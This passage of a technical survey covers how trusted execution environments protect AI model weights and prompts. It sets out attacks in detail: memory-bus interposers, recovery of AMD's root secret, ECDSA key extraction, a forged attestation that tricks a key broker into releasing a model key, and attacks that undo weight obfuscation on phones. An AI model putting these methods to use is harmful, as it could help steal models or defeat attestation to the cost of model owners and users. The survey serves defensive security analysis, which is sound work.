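AMD derives a different attestation secret for each firmware version by hashing repeatedly, starting from a root secret in the chip. In simplified form:

secret for version v − 1 = H(secret for version v)

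Firmware version 10 can calculate the secrets for version 9 and below, but it cannot reverse the hash to get the secret for version 11. An attacker who breaks old firmware should therefore not be able to forge a report from new firmware. The root secret is at the top of the chain, so anyone who has it can calculate the secret for every version.

The researchers exploited a flaw AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the security coprocessor. They then found that AMD had not properly write-protected part of the chip's permanent storage, which let them recover the root secret. The attacker needs full control of the host and its firmware storage but doesn't have to open the machine.

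AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first step as a legacy attack that firmware has blocked since 2021. AMD told the researchers that the second step needed no action because it depends on the first. A remote owner is still at risk, because a malicious host can install the old firmware, extract the root secret and then sign reports that list the newest firmware. Requiring a recent version therefore does not help. The owner has to refuse Milan processors or accept only those that a trusted operator has controlled throughout.

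### Recognizing and restoring encrypted memory

The physical attacks exploit the way server TEEs encrypt memory. The two formulas below compare it with the original SGX, in a form based on *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024), a proposal for a different kind of protection:

server TEEs: ciphertext = Enc(key, address, data)

original SGX: ciphertext = data ⊕ Enc(key, address || counter)

The symbol ⊕ means bitwise XOR. The counter in the original design changes with every write. Without that counter, someone watching the memory wires can recognize repeated values, and someone who can write to the memory can restore old ones.

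Recognizing values is enough to steal a signing key. Attestation commonly uses ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves. Each signature combines the private key d with a fresh secret number k:

s = (z + r × d) / k

Here z comes from the hash of the message, and r and s make up the signature. (The arithmetic is modulo a large prime number.) Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula and calculate d:

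d = (s × k − z) / r

Signing software often uses pieces of k to choose entries from a small precomputed table. An observer who recognizes each entry by its ciphertext learns which ones the program chose, and so learns k. Programmers often write such code to take the same time whatever the key, but that does not hide repeated ciphertext.

Attackers usually restore or change old memory contents through an alias, a second address that leads to the same physical memory. The alias lets them get around the processor's access checks. Because SGX enclaves share one encryption key, a malicious enclave could also use an alias to access another enclave's memory, as Johnson and colleagues warned.

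### Four attacks on server memory

BadRAM creates aliases by making a memory module report twice its real capacity. Chip makers can detect this by checking for aliases at startup. Battering RAM avoids the check by creating the aliases after startup, using an interposer, a small circuit board between the memory module and its socket.

WireTap and TEE.fail also use an interposer, but only to watch the traffic. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup built for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. WireTap's equipment cost about the same and Battering RAM's less than $50, according to The Hacker News (2025). The Ritual engineer estimates that extracting a key takes under 45 minutes with WireTap and about 15 with TEE.fail.

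| Attack | Hardware | Access | What the attacker gets | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | AMD SEV-SNP | The memory modules, or in some cases only software | Access to protected memory | AMD provided mitigations |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | An interposer that changes memory addresses | Reading and writing of SGX memory, including attestation keys | Intel: out of scope, but its cryptographic integrity mode can help |
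| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | An interposer that only observes | An SGX attestation key | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | An interposer that only observes | Intel's certification key for the machine; on AMD, a signing key from a program in a virtual machine | Both: out of scope |

Intel (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 among the chips that TEE.fail affects. Chuang and colleagues took the key from a machine that Intel's attestation rated as fully up to date. They also attacked an AMD Zen 5 processor with ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from seeing the encrypted data but doesn't stop someone who taps the wires. Intel's cryptographic integrity mode doesn't stop TEE.fail either, because it detects changes to memory and the attack only reads it.

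### Why chip makers gave up replay protection

The original SGX could protect at most 128 megabytes of memory, too little to hold the 140-gigabyte model in the key-release example. The server version raised the limit to 512 gigabytes in 2021, according to *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025), a survey of databases that use TEEs.

Besides slowing the server down, counters for that much memory would take up a lot of space. The original scheme used an 8-byte counter for every 64-byte line, and further counters to protect those:

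512 GB × (1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + …) ≈ 73 GB

The authentication codes would take up still more memory. Johnson and colleagues explain that cloud providers were paying for this memory and that customers had started putting whole applications inside enclaves. Intel therefore dropped the counters and relied on data centres to keep physical attackers out.

That was a reasonable choice for cloud computing, and TEEs could hardly protect large AI models without it. But owners cannot reverse it on the servers they already have, because a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption, as Intel told Chuang and colleagues. Designers of future chips may not have to make the same choice. *Secure Scattered Memory* reports that splitting data into shares to prevent replays causes a 10% slowdown compared with the encryption that servers use now.

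### A stolen attestation key in one release decision

A leaked model key decrypts one file, but an attacker with a stolen attestation key can falsely claim to be running any program in a TEE and collect the keys to many files, including models trained later.

Suppose a customer has extracted the certification key from a TDX server, and an AI company's key broker holds K, the key to its 140-gigabyte model. The customer connects from an ordinary machine with no TEE. The broker sends a nonce, n. The customer's software generates a key pair, calculates SHA-512(n || public key) as a real TEE would, and puts the result in a report, along with the approved measurements copied from the company's release policy. It then creates an attestation key, certifies that key with the stolen one, and uses it to sign the report.

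| The broker's check | What it finds | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | A valid chain from Intel for a real, up-to-date server | The report was written on another machine |
| Nonce | The correct value | The customer's software copied it |
| Measurements | The approved model server | A different program is running |
| Debug setting | Off | Ordinary memory, open to the administrator |
| Public key | Bound to the report | The customer has the private key |
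| GPU report | A protected NVIDIA GPU | The GPU is in another computer |

Every check succeeds, so the broker encrypts K with the customer's public key. The customer decrypts K, uses it to decrypt the weights, and can then copy the weights anywhere. Binding the public key to the report stops an attacker who relays a genuine report, but it doesn't help here because the customer chose the public key.

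Researchers have carried out the main parts of this attack on other systems. The WireTap team used a forged report to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain with encrypted data, and received the network's shared secret. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation with a report from a different computer while running a language model's chat interface without a TEE. A user of such a service would send private prompts to an unprotected machine.

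A customer who can watch the server's memory may be able to take a key without forging anything. Chuang and colleagues also took a private key directly from an enclave belonging to Secret. In the release example, the approved program keeps a similar temporary key in memory to receive K, so that temporary key would be an obvious target.

### Where the vendors' reply holds

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel took the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM and did not register them as vulnerabilities. AMD's and Intel's TEEs therefore do not meet the Confidential Computing Consortium's expectation that a TEE resist basic physical attacks.

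AMD has sometimes fixed physical attacks that it considered outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for one such attack. A vendor that calls an attack "out of scope" has not promised to fix it, but may still be able to.

In a guarded cloud data centre, the vendors' position is mostly sound. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's sites. An attacker would have to bring in the equipment, attach it to the right server and leave unnoticed. These controls stop other tenants and outside criminals, but the owner has to trust the cloud company to guard the building, and the TEE was meant to avoid trusting that company. An employee with access to the servers might need only 15 minutes. A government could also secretly order the company to cooperate, and investigators could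 then use the company's control of its software and network in ways that are harder to notice than an interposer.

The reply fails when the customer owns the server. The model's owner wants to keep the weights from this customer, who has physical access to the machine and can work on it for weeks. Equipment costing $1,000 is cheap compared with a valuable model. The GPU's memory is harder to tap, but the weights and K pass through the processor's memory first. On-premises products that rely on today's server TEEs therefore protect weights against malware and remote administrators, but much less against a determined owner of the hardware.

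A contract still gives some protection. A forged report identifies the chip whose key the attacker stole, so the AI company can tell which customer's server it came from if it has recorded which customer has which chip. The risk of being identified may deter an established business, but it is unlikely to deter an intelligence service or an employee who plans to leave.

### Location evidence and approved machines

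Until the hardware improves, an owner can try to release keys only to machines in guarded places. An ordinary attestation report does not show where a machine is, so the owner needs separate evidence.

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes that the organization running the servers sign a list of their processors' permanent identifiers. A verifier first checks the normal attestation report and then looks for the chip's identifier in the list. An attacker who extracts a key from a server at home can sign a valid report, but the verifier will reject it because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that server's chip, which is not on the list. The extra check takes about five milliseconds.

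Other schemes offer similar evidence:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider, with a key that AMD certifies | Only for SEV-SNP, and intended for cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Only for SGX and TDX |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | More complex, and exposed to attacks on TPMs |
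| TEE Anchor | Any organization | Depends on that organization's list and physical security |

In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) compare two of these, Intel's scheme and Data Center Execution Assurance. Intel's is simpler, but only Data Center Execution Assurance checks the hypervisor. They also point out that under both schemes, if a dishonest operator takes an approved server out of the building, the server can keep producing valid evidence until its endorsement expires or someone updates the inventory.

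These schemes work well for a model in a cloud data centre, because an AI company can approve a few thousand chips individually. They add little on a customer's premises, where the customer would vouch for its own machine. The AI company could instead inspect the site or require the customer to use a guarded facility run by someone else.

Revocation helps only after someone discovers the theft. Sakurai's design lets the organization remove a chip from its list without waiting for the chip maker. With Intel's scheme, a factory reset gives the server a new identity, and endorsements of the old identity no longer apply. But a thief who still has the server can extract its new key too, because neither measure changes the memory encryption.

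Tamper resistance would make it harder to get the physical access these attacks rely on. A sealed case could erase its keys when someone opens it, and memory inside the processor's package would be harder to tap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that hardware meant to enforce AI rules will need strong protection against tampering, possibly by states, and that this requires more research. The same is true of hardware that protects model weights a state might want to steal.

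### Signature algorithms and the December 2026 statement

All of these checks work only if nobody can forge a signature without the private key. Intel's data-centre attestation uses ECDSA, as the title of Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation* indicates, and AMD's chip-specific attestation keys are also ECDSA keys. Anyone who found a practical way to calculate an ECDSA private key from its public key could forge reports without access to a server.

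Replacing the signature algorithm is harder than updating a website because the chip maker has to supply new firmware and certificates, and every verifier has to accept them. Firmware updates can change some of the signing code, but on AMD's processors the first code to run is permanently built into the chip, and it checks the signature on the next piece of firmware. If the algorithm used for that check were broken, an attacker could load malicious firmware with a forged signature, and new attestation software would not fix the problem.

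On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had informed the US government and now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems.

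The companies did not name the affected algorithms or say how much computing power an attack would take, and they are withholding their methods. They did not mention TEEs, TPMs or attestation. The statement therefore does not establish that anyone can forge an attestation report or assure owners that ECDSA is secure.

Three days earlier, eight technology companies had backed the US government's call for a faster transition, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The eight included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which all run large clouds, but not Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, which would have to supply new attestation keys for their chips.

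An AI company can change part of the system on its own. The approved program and the key service are both software, so they can use ML-KEM to protect K from "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks as it travels to the server. Attestation signatures are less exposed to such attacks, because a broker checks each one immediately and a forgery made years later cannot change a past decision.

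## Protecting models on phones and other customer devices

An app that runs an AI model on the phone works without a network connection, and the user's photos and messages never have to leave the device. But the app's maker has to give a copy of the model to everyone who installs the app. The model can therefore be on as many devices as a film, most of them owned by people the maker doesn't know.

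### Models that anyone could copy

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined 46,753 Android apps from US and Chinese app stores. They found 1,468 that ran models on the phone, and 602 of these (41%) stored the model unencrypted, so anyone could unpack the app and copy the model. For encrypted models, they ran the app and searched the phone's memory for the decrypted copy. This simple attack succeeded for 66% of the apps that protected their models. Some developers had encrypted their models several times, but their apps still had to decrypt the models before using them.

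Many app makers buy their models from specialist companies, so one theft can affect many apps. Eighteen of the models the researchers extracted were used in 347 apps. Some of the stolen models did liveness detection, which checks that a camera sees a real person and not a photograph. An attacker with such a model can search undetected for an image that fools it.

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defenses, describes a study of more than 200,000 Android apps, from which researchers extracted 16,500 models. Taking the model straight from the app's installation file worked for about 49% of models. Attacks that read memory or side channels worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps, so encrypting the file deters some thieves. Thieves also used to have to get an extracted model running themselves. The tool DeMistify automates this and ran 82.73% of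 the models it took from apps, according to *NeuroDeX* (2025).

Apple's devices have similar gaps. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) reports that 368 of 1,137 files associated with Core ML, Apple's system for running models on its devices, exposed learned parameters in plaintext. The researchers also altered weights on a test device running iOS 26.1 and then restored the originals. Not all of these models are worth stealing, but the test shows that plaintext weights are open to tampering as well as copying.

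### Why a model strains a phone's TEE

A phone's TEE suits DRM because the secrets are small. Widevine's keybox is 128 bytes and a content key is 16 bytes. The film goes through a video decoder, which manufacturers have already connected to restricted memory.

A language model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up three gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or 0.75 gigabytes at four bits, and the device has to read nearly all of it for every token. TEEs on small devices often have no more than 128 megabytes of protected memory. A manufacturer can reserve more, but other apps then lose that memory even when nobody is using the model. Wang, Shi and colleagues explain in *TZ-LLM* that keeping the model in protected memory wastes memory between requests, but loading it for each request delays the answer.

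Speed is the other difficulty. Drivers in the ordinary operating system normally control a phone's GPU and its neural processing unit (NPU), a component designed for AI calculations, so a program in the TEE can usually use only the main processor. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) cites a slowdown of up to 50 times for models that run entirely in a TEE. In the paper's own test on a desktop computer with SGX, a small image classifier called AlexNet processed 6.6 images per second inside the TEE and 495 on an unprotected GPU.

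### Splitting the work with a GPU

Neural networks alternate between large matrix multiplications and simpler steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The simpler steps make up only about 1.5% of the calculation in the image classifiers that researchers first studied. Slalom, a 2019 design, therefore keeps them in the TEE and sends the multiplications to an untrusted GPU. It hides the user's data from the GPU and checks the GPU's results. Zhang and colleagues set out the mathematics of hiding the data and checking the results, and use it in their own design.

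Let W be a matrix of weights and x the input. The TEE rounds the numbers to integers and works modulo a prime p, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by p. To keep the example small, let p be 101, and let

W = [2 1; 3 4] (a semicolon separates the rows)

x = (5, 6)

The TEE needs Wx, which is (16, 39). Before the input arrives, it picks a random r, say (70, 98), and calculates Wr:

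Wr = (238, 602) = (36, 97) modulo 101

It then sends the GPU the blinded input:

x + r = (75, 104) = (75, 3) modulo 101

The GPU multiplies this by W and returns:

W(x + r) = (153, 237) = (52, 35) modulo 101

Finally, the TEE subtracts Wr:

(52 − 36, 35 − 97) = (16, −62) = (16, 39) modulo 101

The GPU gets no information about x from (75, 3), which could hide any input because every value of r was equally likely. The TEE must use a new r every time, because the difference between two inputs blinded with the same r equals the difference between the real inputs. Calculating Wr takes as much work as calculating Wx, so the method saves time only if the TEE or the model's provider calculates a supply of Wr values in advance.

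A dishonest GPU could return a wrong answer. Freivalds' test, an older method for checking matrix products, detects this cheaply. The TEE picks a secret random vector s, say (3, 7), and calculates sW = (27, 31) in advance. For any input z and answer y, it then checks whether

s · y = (sW) · z modulo p

In the example, z is (75, 3) and y is (52, 35). The left side is 401 and the right side is 2,118, and both leave a remainder of 98 when divided by 101. If the GPU had returned (52, 36), the left side would have been 408, which leaves a remainder of 4. A wrong answer has a 1/p chance of passing, which is one in 101 here and negligible with a large prime. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the test needs about 8,000 multiplications, compared with nearly 17 million for the product itself.

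Slalom does not hide the model's weights, which the GPU needs in plaintext. This is acceptable for a user who wants to hide a prompt from a server's operator, but on a phone, the model's maker wants to protect the weights from the untrusted party who owns the GPU.

### Keeping part of the model in the TEE

Other designers put only the most revealing weights in the TEE. Zhang and colleagues tested five such schemes by trying to steal the models. They assumed that the attacker could download a similar public model and query the protected one, but that the queries would number less than 1% of its training examples. The attacker copied the exposed weights into the public model and then trained it on the protected model's answers.

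The table shows results for ResNet18, an image classifier, on a task with ten categories, where guessing would score 10%. The last column is the stolen copy's accuracy divided by the accuracy an attacker achieves when the whole model is in the TEE, averaged over three models and four datasets.

| Scheme | What the TEE protects | Accuracy of the stolen copy | Average relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
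| No protection | Nothing | 95.9% | 4.28 |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 87.6% | 3.92 |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 93.9% | 4.03 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 89.9% | 3.91 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | 92.6% | 3.76 |
| ShadowNet | The simpler steps, with the other layers disguised | 91.6% | 4.28 |
| TEESlice | Small private additions to a public model | 31.4% | 1.23 |
| Whole model in the TEE | Everything | 19.9% | 1.00 |

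Putting more of the model in the TEE helps, but there is no reliable rule for how much is enough. Protecting AlexNet's last layers was sufficient on one dataset when the TEE did 39% of the calculations, but on another the TEE had to do all of them. On average, the schemes with an adjustable share needed 82% to 95% of the calculations in the TEE to match full protection against theft, which leaves little for the GPU to speed up.

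These schemes fail because developers train the model before dividing it. Training on private data changes weights throughout the model, so any part sent to the GPU contains some of what the model learned.

TEESlice, the design by Zhang and colleagues, reverses the order. The developer starts with a public model, leaves its weights unchanged, and adds small "slices" that connect its layers. Each slice is about 18 times smaller than the layer it feeds into, and the developer trains only the slices on the private data. The training program repeatedly removes the least important slices and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the target. The GPU runs the public model's multiplications on blinded inputs, Freivalds' test checks the results, and the slices stay in the TEE.

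TEESlice ran about 5% of the calculations in the TEE. On the desktop computer, ResNet18 handled 64 images per second with TEESlice, compared with 8 when run entirely inside the TEE and 289 without protection. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 93.7% on the ten-category task and from 79.9% to 76.8% on the hundred-category task, although the average loss across all the larger models was 0.34%. Zhang and colleagues did not test a phone. The method also requires a public model to build on, so it cannot protect a model whose maker trained every weight privately.

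Developers often customize language models with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Putting every adapter in the TEE is slow because data must enter and leave the TEE at each one. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly protects only the adapters that would help a thief most and leaves the others to the GPU. This saves time, but it again relies on judging which private weights are safe to expose, and that judgement failed in the earlier schemes.

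### Disguising the weights

ShadowNet and several later designs disguise all the large matrices before sending them to the GPU. The GPU multiplies the input by a disguised matrix, and the TEE corrects the result. The correction must take much less computation than the multiplication, or the TEE might as well do the multiplication itself. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) surveyed these schemes for language models in *Game of Arrows* and found that nearly all of them shuffle the matrix's columns, multiply them by secret numbers, or do both.

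If you picture a column as an arrow, multiplying it by a number makes the arrow longer or shorter, and shuffling changes its place in the list, but neither operation changes its direction.

An attacker can exploit this if the model's maker started from a public base model, because fine-tuning barely changes the columns' directions. Suppose the base model has the columns (3, 4) and (4, −3), and fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 4.0) and (4.0, −2.9). The TEE halves the first, doubles the second and swaps them, so the attacker sees (8.0, −5.8) and (1.55, 2.0). The column (8.0, −5.8) points in almost exactly the same direction as (4, −3) and is nearly at right angles to (3, 4), so the attacker can undo the swap without knowing any secret.

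*Game of Arrows* reports how closely columns match in real models, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. A fine-tuned column was on average 0.0006 away from its original, while the next closest column in the base model was 0.80 away. The paper's attack, ArrowMatch, put more than 99.9% of the columns back in order, then estimated their lengths from the base model and adjusted them using less than 1% of the training data. It was tested against five disguises on BERT-Base, a small language model, which had to judge whether film reviews are positive. The stolen copies scored between 90.4% and 91.7%, compared with 91.9% for the original and 55.3% for an attacker who saw none of its weights.

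If a company trains a model from scratch and never publishes an earlier version, attackers have no public model to use as a guide, and *Game of Arrows* concedes that simple disguises may then work. But fine-tuning a public model is much cheaper, and a company that does so only has to protect the differences between that model and its own.

*Game of Arrows* also proposed a stronger disguise, ArrowCloak. It adds a different multiple of one secret vector v to each column w_i before shuffling:

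disguised column = p_i × w_i + q_i × v

The numbers p_i and q_i are also secret. Adding v changes the arrows' directions, and the TEE can remove its effect by multiplying the input by v once, which takes little compute. The ArrowMatch attack then did only 10% better on average than an attacker who saw no weights. On a computer with SGX, the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input with ArrowCloak and 23.3 seconds when run entirely inside the TEE.

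About a year later, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) showed how to break ArrowCloak. The secret vector v leaves a common trace in every column, which a standard statistical method can find and remove. The attacker can then match the columns to the base model as before. The attack needs no queries or training data. It restored the order of at least 99.92% of the columns, and the rebuilt classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. Using 512 secret vectors instead of one reduced this agreement to 48% in one test, but it gives the TEE much more work, and the attack still restored the order of 99.98% of the columns.

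The mathematical argument for ArrowCloak's security was that recovering the weights amounts to solving "learning with errors", a hard problem of the kind that protects ML-KEM. Liu and colleagues explain that this argument runs in the wrong direction. It rewrites ArrowCloak to look like the hard problem, but a proof would have to show that anyone who breaks ArrowCloak could also solve the hard problem.

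Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, then showed that these disguises all fit one formula:

disguised matrix = (W + S + L) × D × Π

S changes a few scattered weights, L adds a few shared directions, D rescales the columns, and Π shuffles them. The Collapse attack defeats every tested combination of these changes. Some schemes regularly replace their secret values to make an attacker's observations outdated. This helps Collapse by giving the attacker several disguised versions of the same weights, and comparing four of them is enough to isolate L.

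The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the film-review task:

| Scheme | Disguise | Accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | None | 96.7% |
| NNSplitter | Changes a few weights | 96.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffles | 96.3% |
| TSQP | Rescales | 95.7% |
| LoRO | Adds a few shared directions | 96.9% |
| ArrowCloak | Adds a shared direction, rescales and shuffles | 96.1% |
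| New scheme by Zhou and colleagues | Also mixes rows and columns together | 64.0% |
| Attacker sees no weights | Not applicable | 69.5% |

LoRO had seemed especially promising because it reportedly made a model take only 1.49 times as long to answer, compared with 112 times for running everything in the TEE (Xiong et al., 2025). The new scheme does well in the table, but Zhou and colleagues tested it only against the original form of Collapse and do not claim that it is secure in general. ArrowCloak also did well against the one attack its designers had in mind, so the new scheme needs the same kind of hostile testing before anyone relies on it.

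The tests used models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks, so they are weaker evidence of how well a stolen chatbot would write. *SLIM*, a 2026 paper by Wang, Guan and colleagues that proposes another scheme, describes earlier schemes as either secure and slow or fast and insecure.

### Running the whole model in protection

Some designers instead give the TEE more memory and access to the accelerator, so that nothing has to go to an untrusted GPU. *TZ-LLM* does this with TrustZone on existing Arm chips. Its protected memory grows when someone uses the model and shrinks afterwards, freeing the space for other apps. The TEE also starts calculating with the first part of the model while still loading the rest. If loading and prompt processing each take two seconds, overlapping them can bring the total close to two seconds instead of four.

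TZ-LLM also lets the TEE and the ordinary operating system take turns using the NPU. It separates control of the NPU from access to the data, so the TEE does not have to take over everything the ordinary driver does.

*ASGARD* runs the model in a virtual machine instead of TrustZone's secure world. A small hypervisor underneath the phone's operating system keeps the operating system out of the virtual machine's memory and gives the virtual machine protected access to the accelerator. The design works on older Arm chips and with existing proprietary software, and *ASGARD* reports almost no slowdown while the model runs. *LoRO* measured a 112-fold slowdown without an accelerator, which suggests that most of the slowdown comes from losing the accelerator rather than from the isolation.

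Android's version of this technology is called protected KVM. *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists it with TrustZone among the ways to isolate a model on a phone. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture builds protection for virtual machines into the processor, much as SEV-SNP and TDX do on servers. According to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026), such architectures have not yet replaced split designs because few devices have them and accelerators often remain outside the protection.

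Whole-model designs avoid the weaknesses of disguised weights, but they put a lot of new code in the protected area. Zhao's attack on Widevine needed only one unchecked value in a much smaller program. A bug in a language model's software could be worse in TrustZone, where secure-world code can read the rest of the phone's memory. To reduce this risk, ASGARD's developers removed as much code as they could from the virtual machine. These designs protect against software attacks much better than against someone who taps the memory chips, because the phone's owner has unlimited time with the hardware and TrustZone does not encrypt memory by default.

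### Licenses for a single device

A model's maker can also tie the model key K to one device. The device's TPM or secure chip creates a key pair and keeps the private key. The maker checks the chip's certificate, encrypts K with the public key and sends the result as a license. Every customer can download the same encrypted model, but each license works only on the device that requested it. The maker can also have the chip seal K to an approved boot state.

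Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, propose such licenses as part of a standard for running AI on personal computers and office workstations. Both are independent researchers, and one has applied for patents on parts of the wider design. They believe binding model weights to hardware in this way is new, although DRM uses the same principle. PowerDVD sealed its disc keys to one computer, and Widevine encrypts its session keys for one phone. *MirageNet* (2026) uses a similar arrangement, in which the developer encrypts the model before shipping it and the user's TEE holds the key.

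A device license prevents a customer from buying one copy of a model and installing it on fifty machines, and it prevents a thief from using the model on a stolen disk. But if only a TPM protects the model, the device's administrator could still find the decrypted weights by searching the device's memory, as Sun and colleagues did with phone apps. To prevent this, a TEE has to receive the key and run the model, which brings back the problems of memory and speed.

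Licenses also make repairs harder, because a customer who replaces a broken motherboard needs a new license and the maker has to decide whether the old machine is still in use. For a mass-market app, separate licenses do not limit the damage from a theft, because every device decrypts the same weights.

### OML and control without special hardware

In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) want owners to keep control of models that anyone can download and run on ordinary hardware. The name stands for open-access (people should be able to run the model locally), monetizable (its owner should get paid for its use) and loyal (it should work only for purposes the owner permits).

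In the ideal version, the user sends the owner a short code calculated from each input x. The owner returns a permission token, p, which is valid only for that input. The model gives its normal answer if the token is valid and a useless one otherwise.

The token check has to be mixed so deeply into the model's calculations that removing it would destroy the model. If the check were a separate step before the model runs, the user could delete it because they have the whole program, much as a phone's owner could remove an expiry check from an unprotected DRM module.

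Cheng and colleagues prove that no scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted queries, since the answers eventually reveal what the model does. They also show that the ideal version is possible if a very strong form of program scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, exists for AI models. They expect that a full solution will take years of research. A third result estimates how many permitted answers an attacker needs to train a good copy:

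N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here d measures the complexity of the model, ε is the error the attacker will tolerate, δ is the chance of failing and C is a constant. To halve the error, the attacker needs about four times as many answers. An owner who sells permission for each query therefore also has to limit how many queries each customer can buy.

OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, is much less ambitious. The owner trains the model to answer certain unusual, secret questions in ways that no other model would. These question-and-answer pairs are called fingerprints. Companies that host the model put down a deposit. If a host runs the model without paying, the owner can ask one of the secret questions, recognize the answer and claim the deposit. The developers call this "next-day security" because it punishes misuse after the fact. It adds almost no overhead to running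 the model, and users can inspect the weights, which a TEE would prevent.

Fingerprints work best against a company that offers a stolen model as a public service, because the owner can query it. They do little against someone who runs the model in private and has never put down a deposit. Further training might also erase the fingerprints, which Cheng and colleagues list as an open problem. OML 1.0 does not meet their definition of loyalty, which requires blocking a forbidden use before the model answers.

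## Protecting and authenticating what a model produces

A TEE that hides a model's weights still has to release the model's answers. The user may want an answer kept private, a later recipient may want to know where it came from, and the model's owner may want to limit what people do with it. Encryption can keep an answer private and a signature can show its origin, but neither controls what people do with an answer they can read.

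### Encrypting prompts and replies

An ordinary secure web connection encrypts a prompt only as far as the AI company's servers, where the company's software and staff can read it. To prevent this, the user's device can encrypt the prompt to a key that exists only inside a TEE. The exchange resembles attested key release, except that the user's device checks the attestation and the secret it releases is the prompt.

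The device sends a nonce and gets back a public key bound to an attestation report. If the report passes its checks, the device creates its own temporary key pair, and each side combines its private key with the other's public key to calculate the same shared secret. From this secret, both sides derive two keys:

encrypted prompt = Enc(request key, prompt)

encrypted reply = Enc(reply key, answer)

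The company's network carries both messages but cannot decrypt them. If both sides use new key pairs for every session and delete them afterwards, someone who records the messages and later breaks into the server cannot decrypt them either.

WhatsApp uses this method to summarize messages and suggest replies. Its chats are end-to-end encrypted, so its owner, Meta, cannot read them, but some AI features need larger models than a phone can run. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a service that runs these models in AMD SEV-SNP virtual machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

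The phone first gets an anonymous credential, which shows, without identifying the user, that it is running a genuine copy of WhatsApp. It connects through another company's relay, which hides its internet address from Meta. A load balancer that has no information about the user then chooses a TEE. The phone checks the TEE's attestation and looks for the measurements in a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. To run a version that copied messages, Meta would have to list it in the log, where researchers could find it.

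The phone then sends the encrypted request. A program in the TEE passes the messages to one or more models and combines the results. The TEE encrypts the reply with a key that only it and the phone have, then sends it back. After the session, the TEE can no longer access the messages.

Before the launch, the security company Trail of Bits audited the service and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes four in detail:

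| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement did not cover some configuration files | Load malicious code at startup, for example to copy every message | Strict checks on the settings in these files |
| The measurement did not cover the tables that describe the hardware | Invent a device with access to protected memory | A bootloader that verifies the tables |
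| The phone believed the firmware version stated in the report | Pass off old, vulnerable firmware as new | Checking the version in AMD's certificate |
| The report contained no nonce | Reuse a stolen report and its keys indefinitely | A random value from the phone in every report |

Because the nonce was missing, an attacker who briefly broke in and copied a TEE's report and connection keys could have kept running a fake server anywhere, and phones would have sent their messages to it. All four flaws were mistakes in how Meta had used the hardware. The BadAML attack exploits the same gap in the hardware tables. Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

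A phone would also accept a report forged with a stolen attestation key, so Meta added controls on which processors to trust. Apple designed its similar service to limit what an attacker gains from breaking into one server. According to *Private Cloud Compute*, each device encrypts its request for only a small group of servers. The load balancer that picks the group receives no information identifying the user, so an attacker who controls one server cannot direct a chosen person's requests to it.

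Apple built Private Cloud Compute on its own chips and extended it to Google's cloud in 2026, using Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation of the most sensitive components there relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A key stolen from one vendor's chip should therefore not be enough to forge the attestation.

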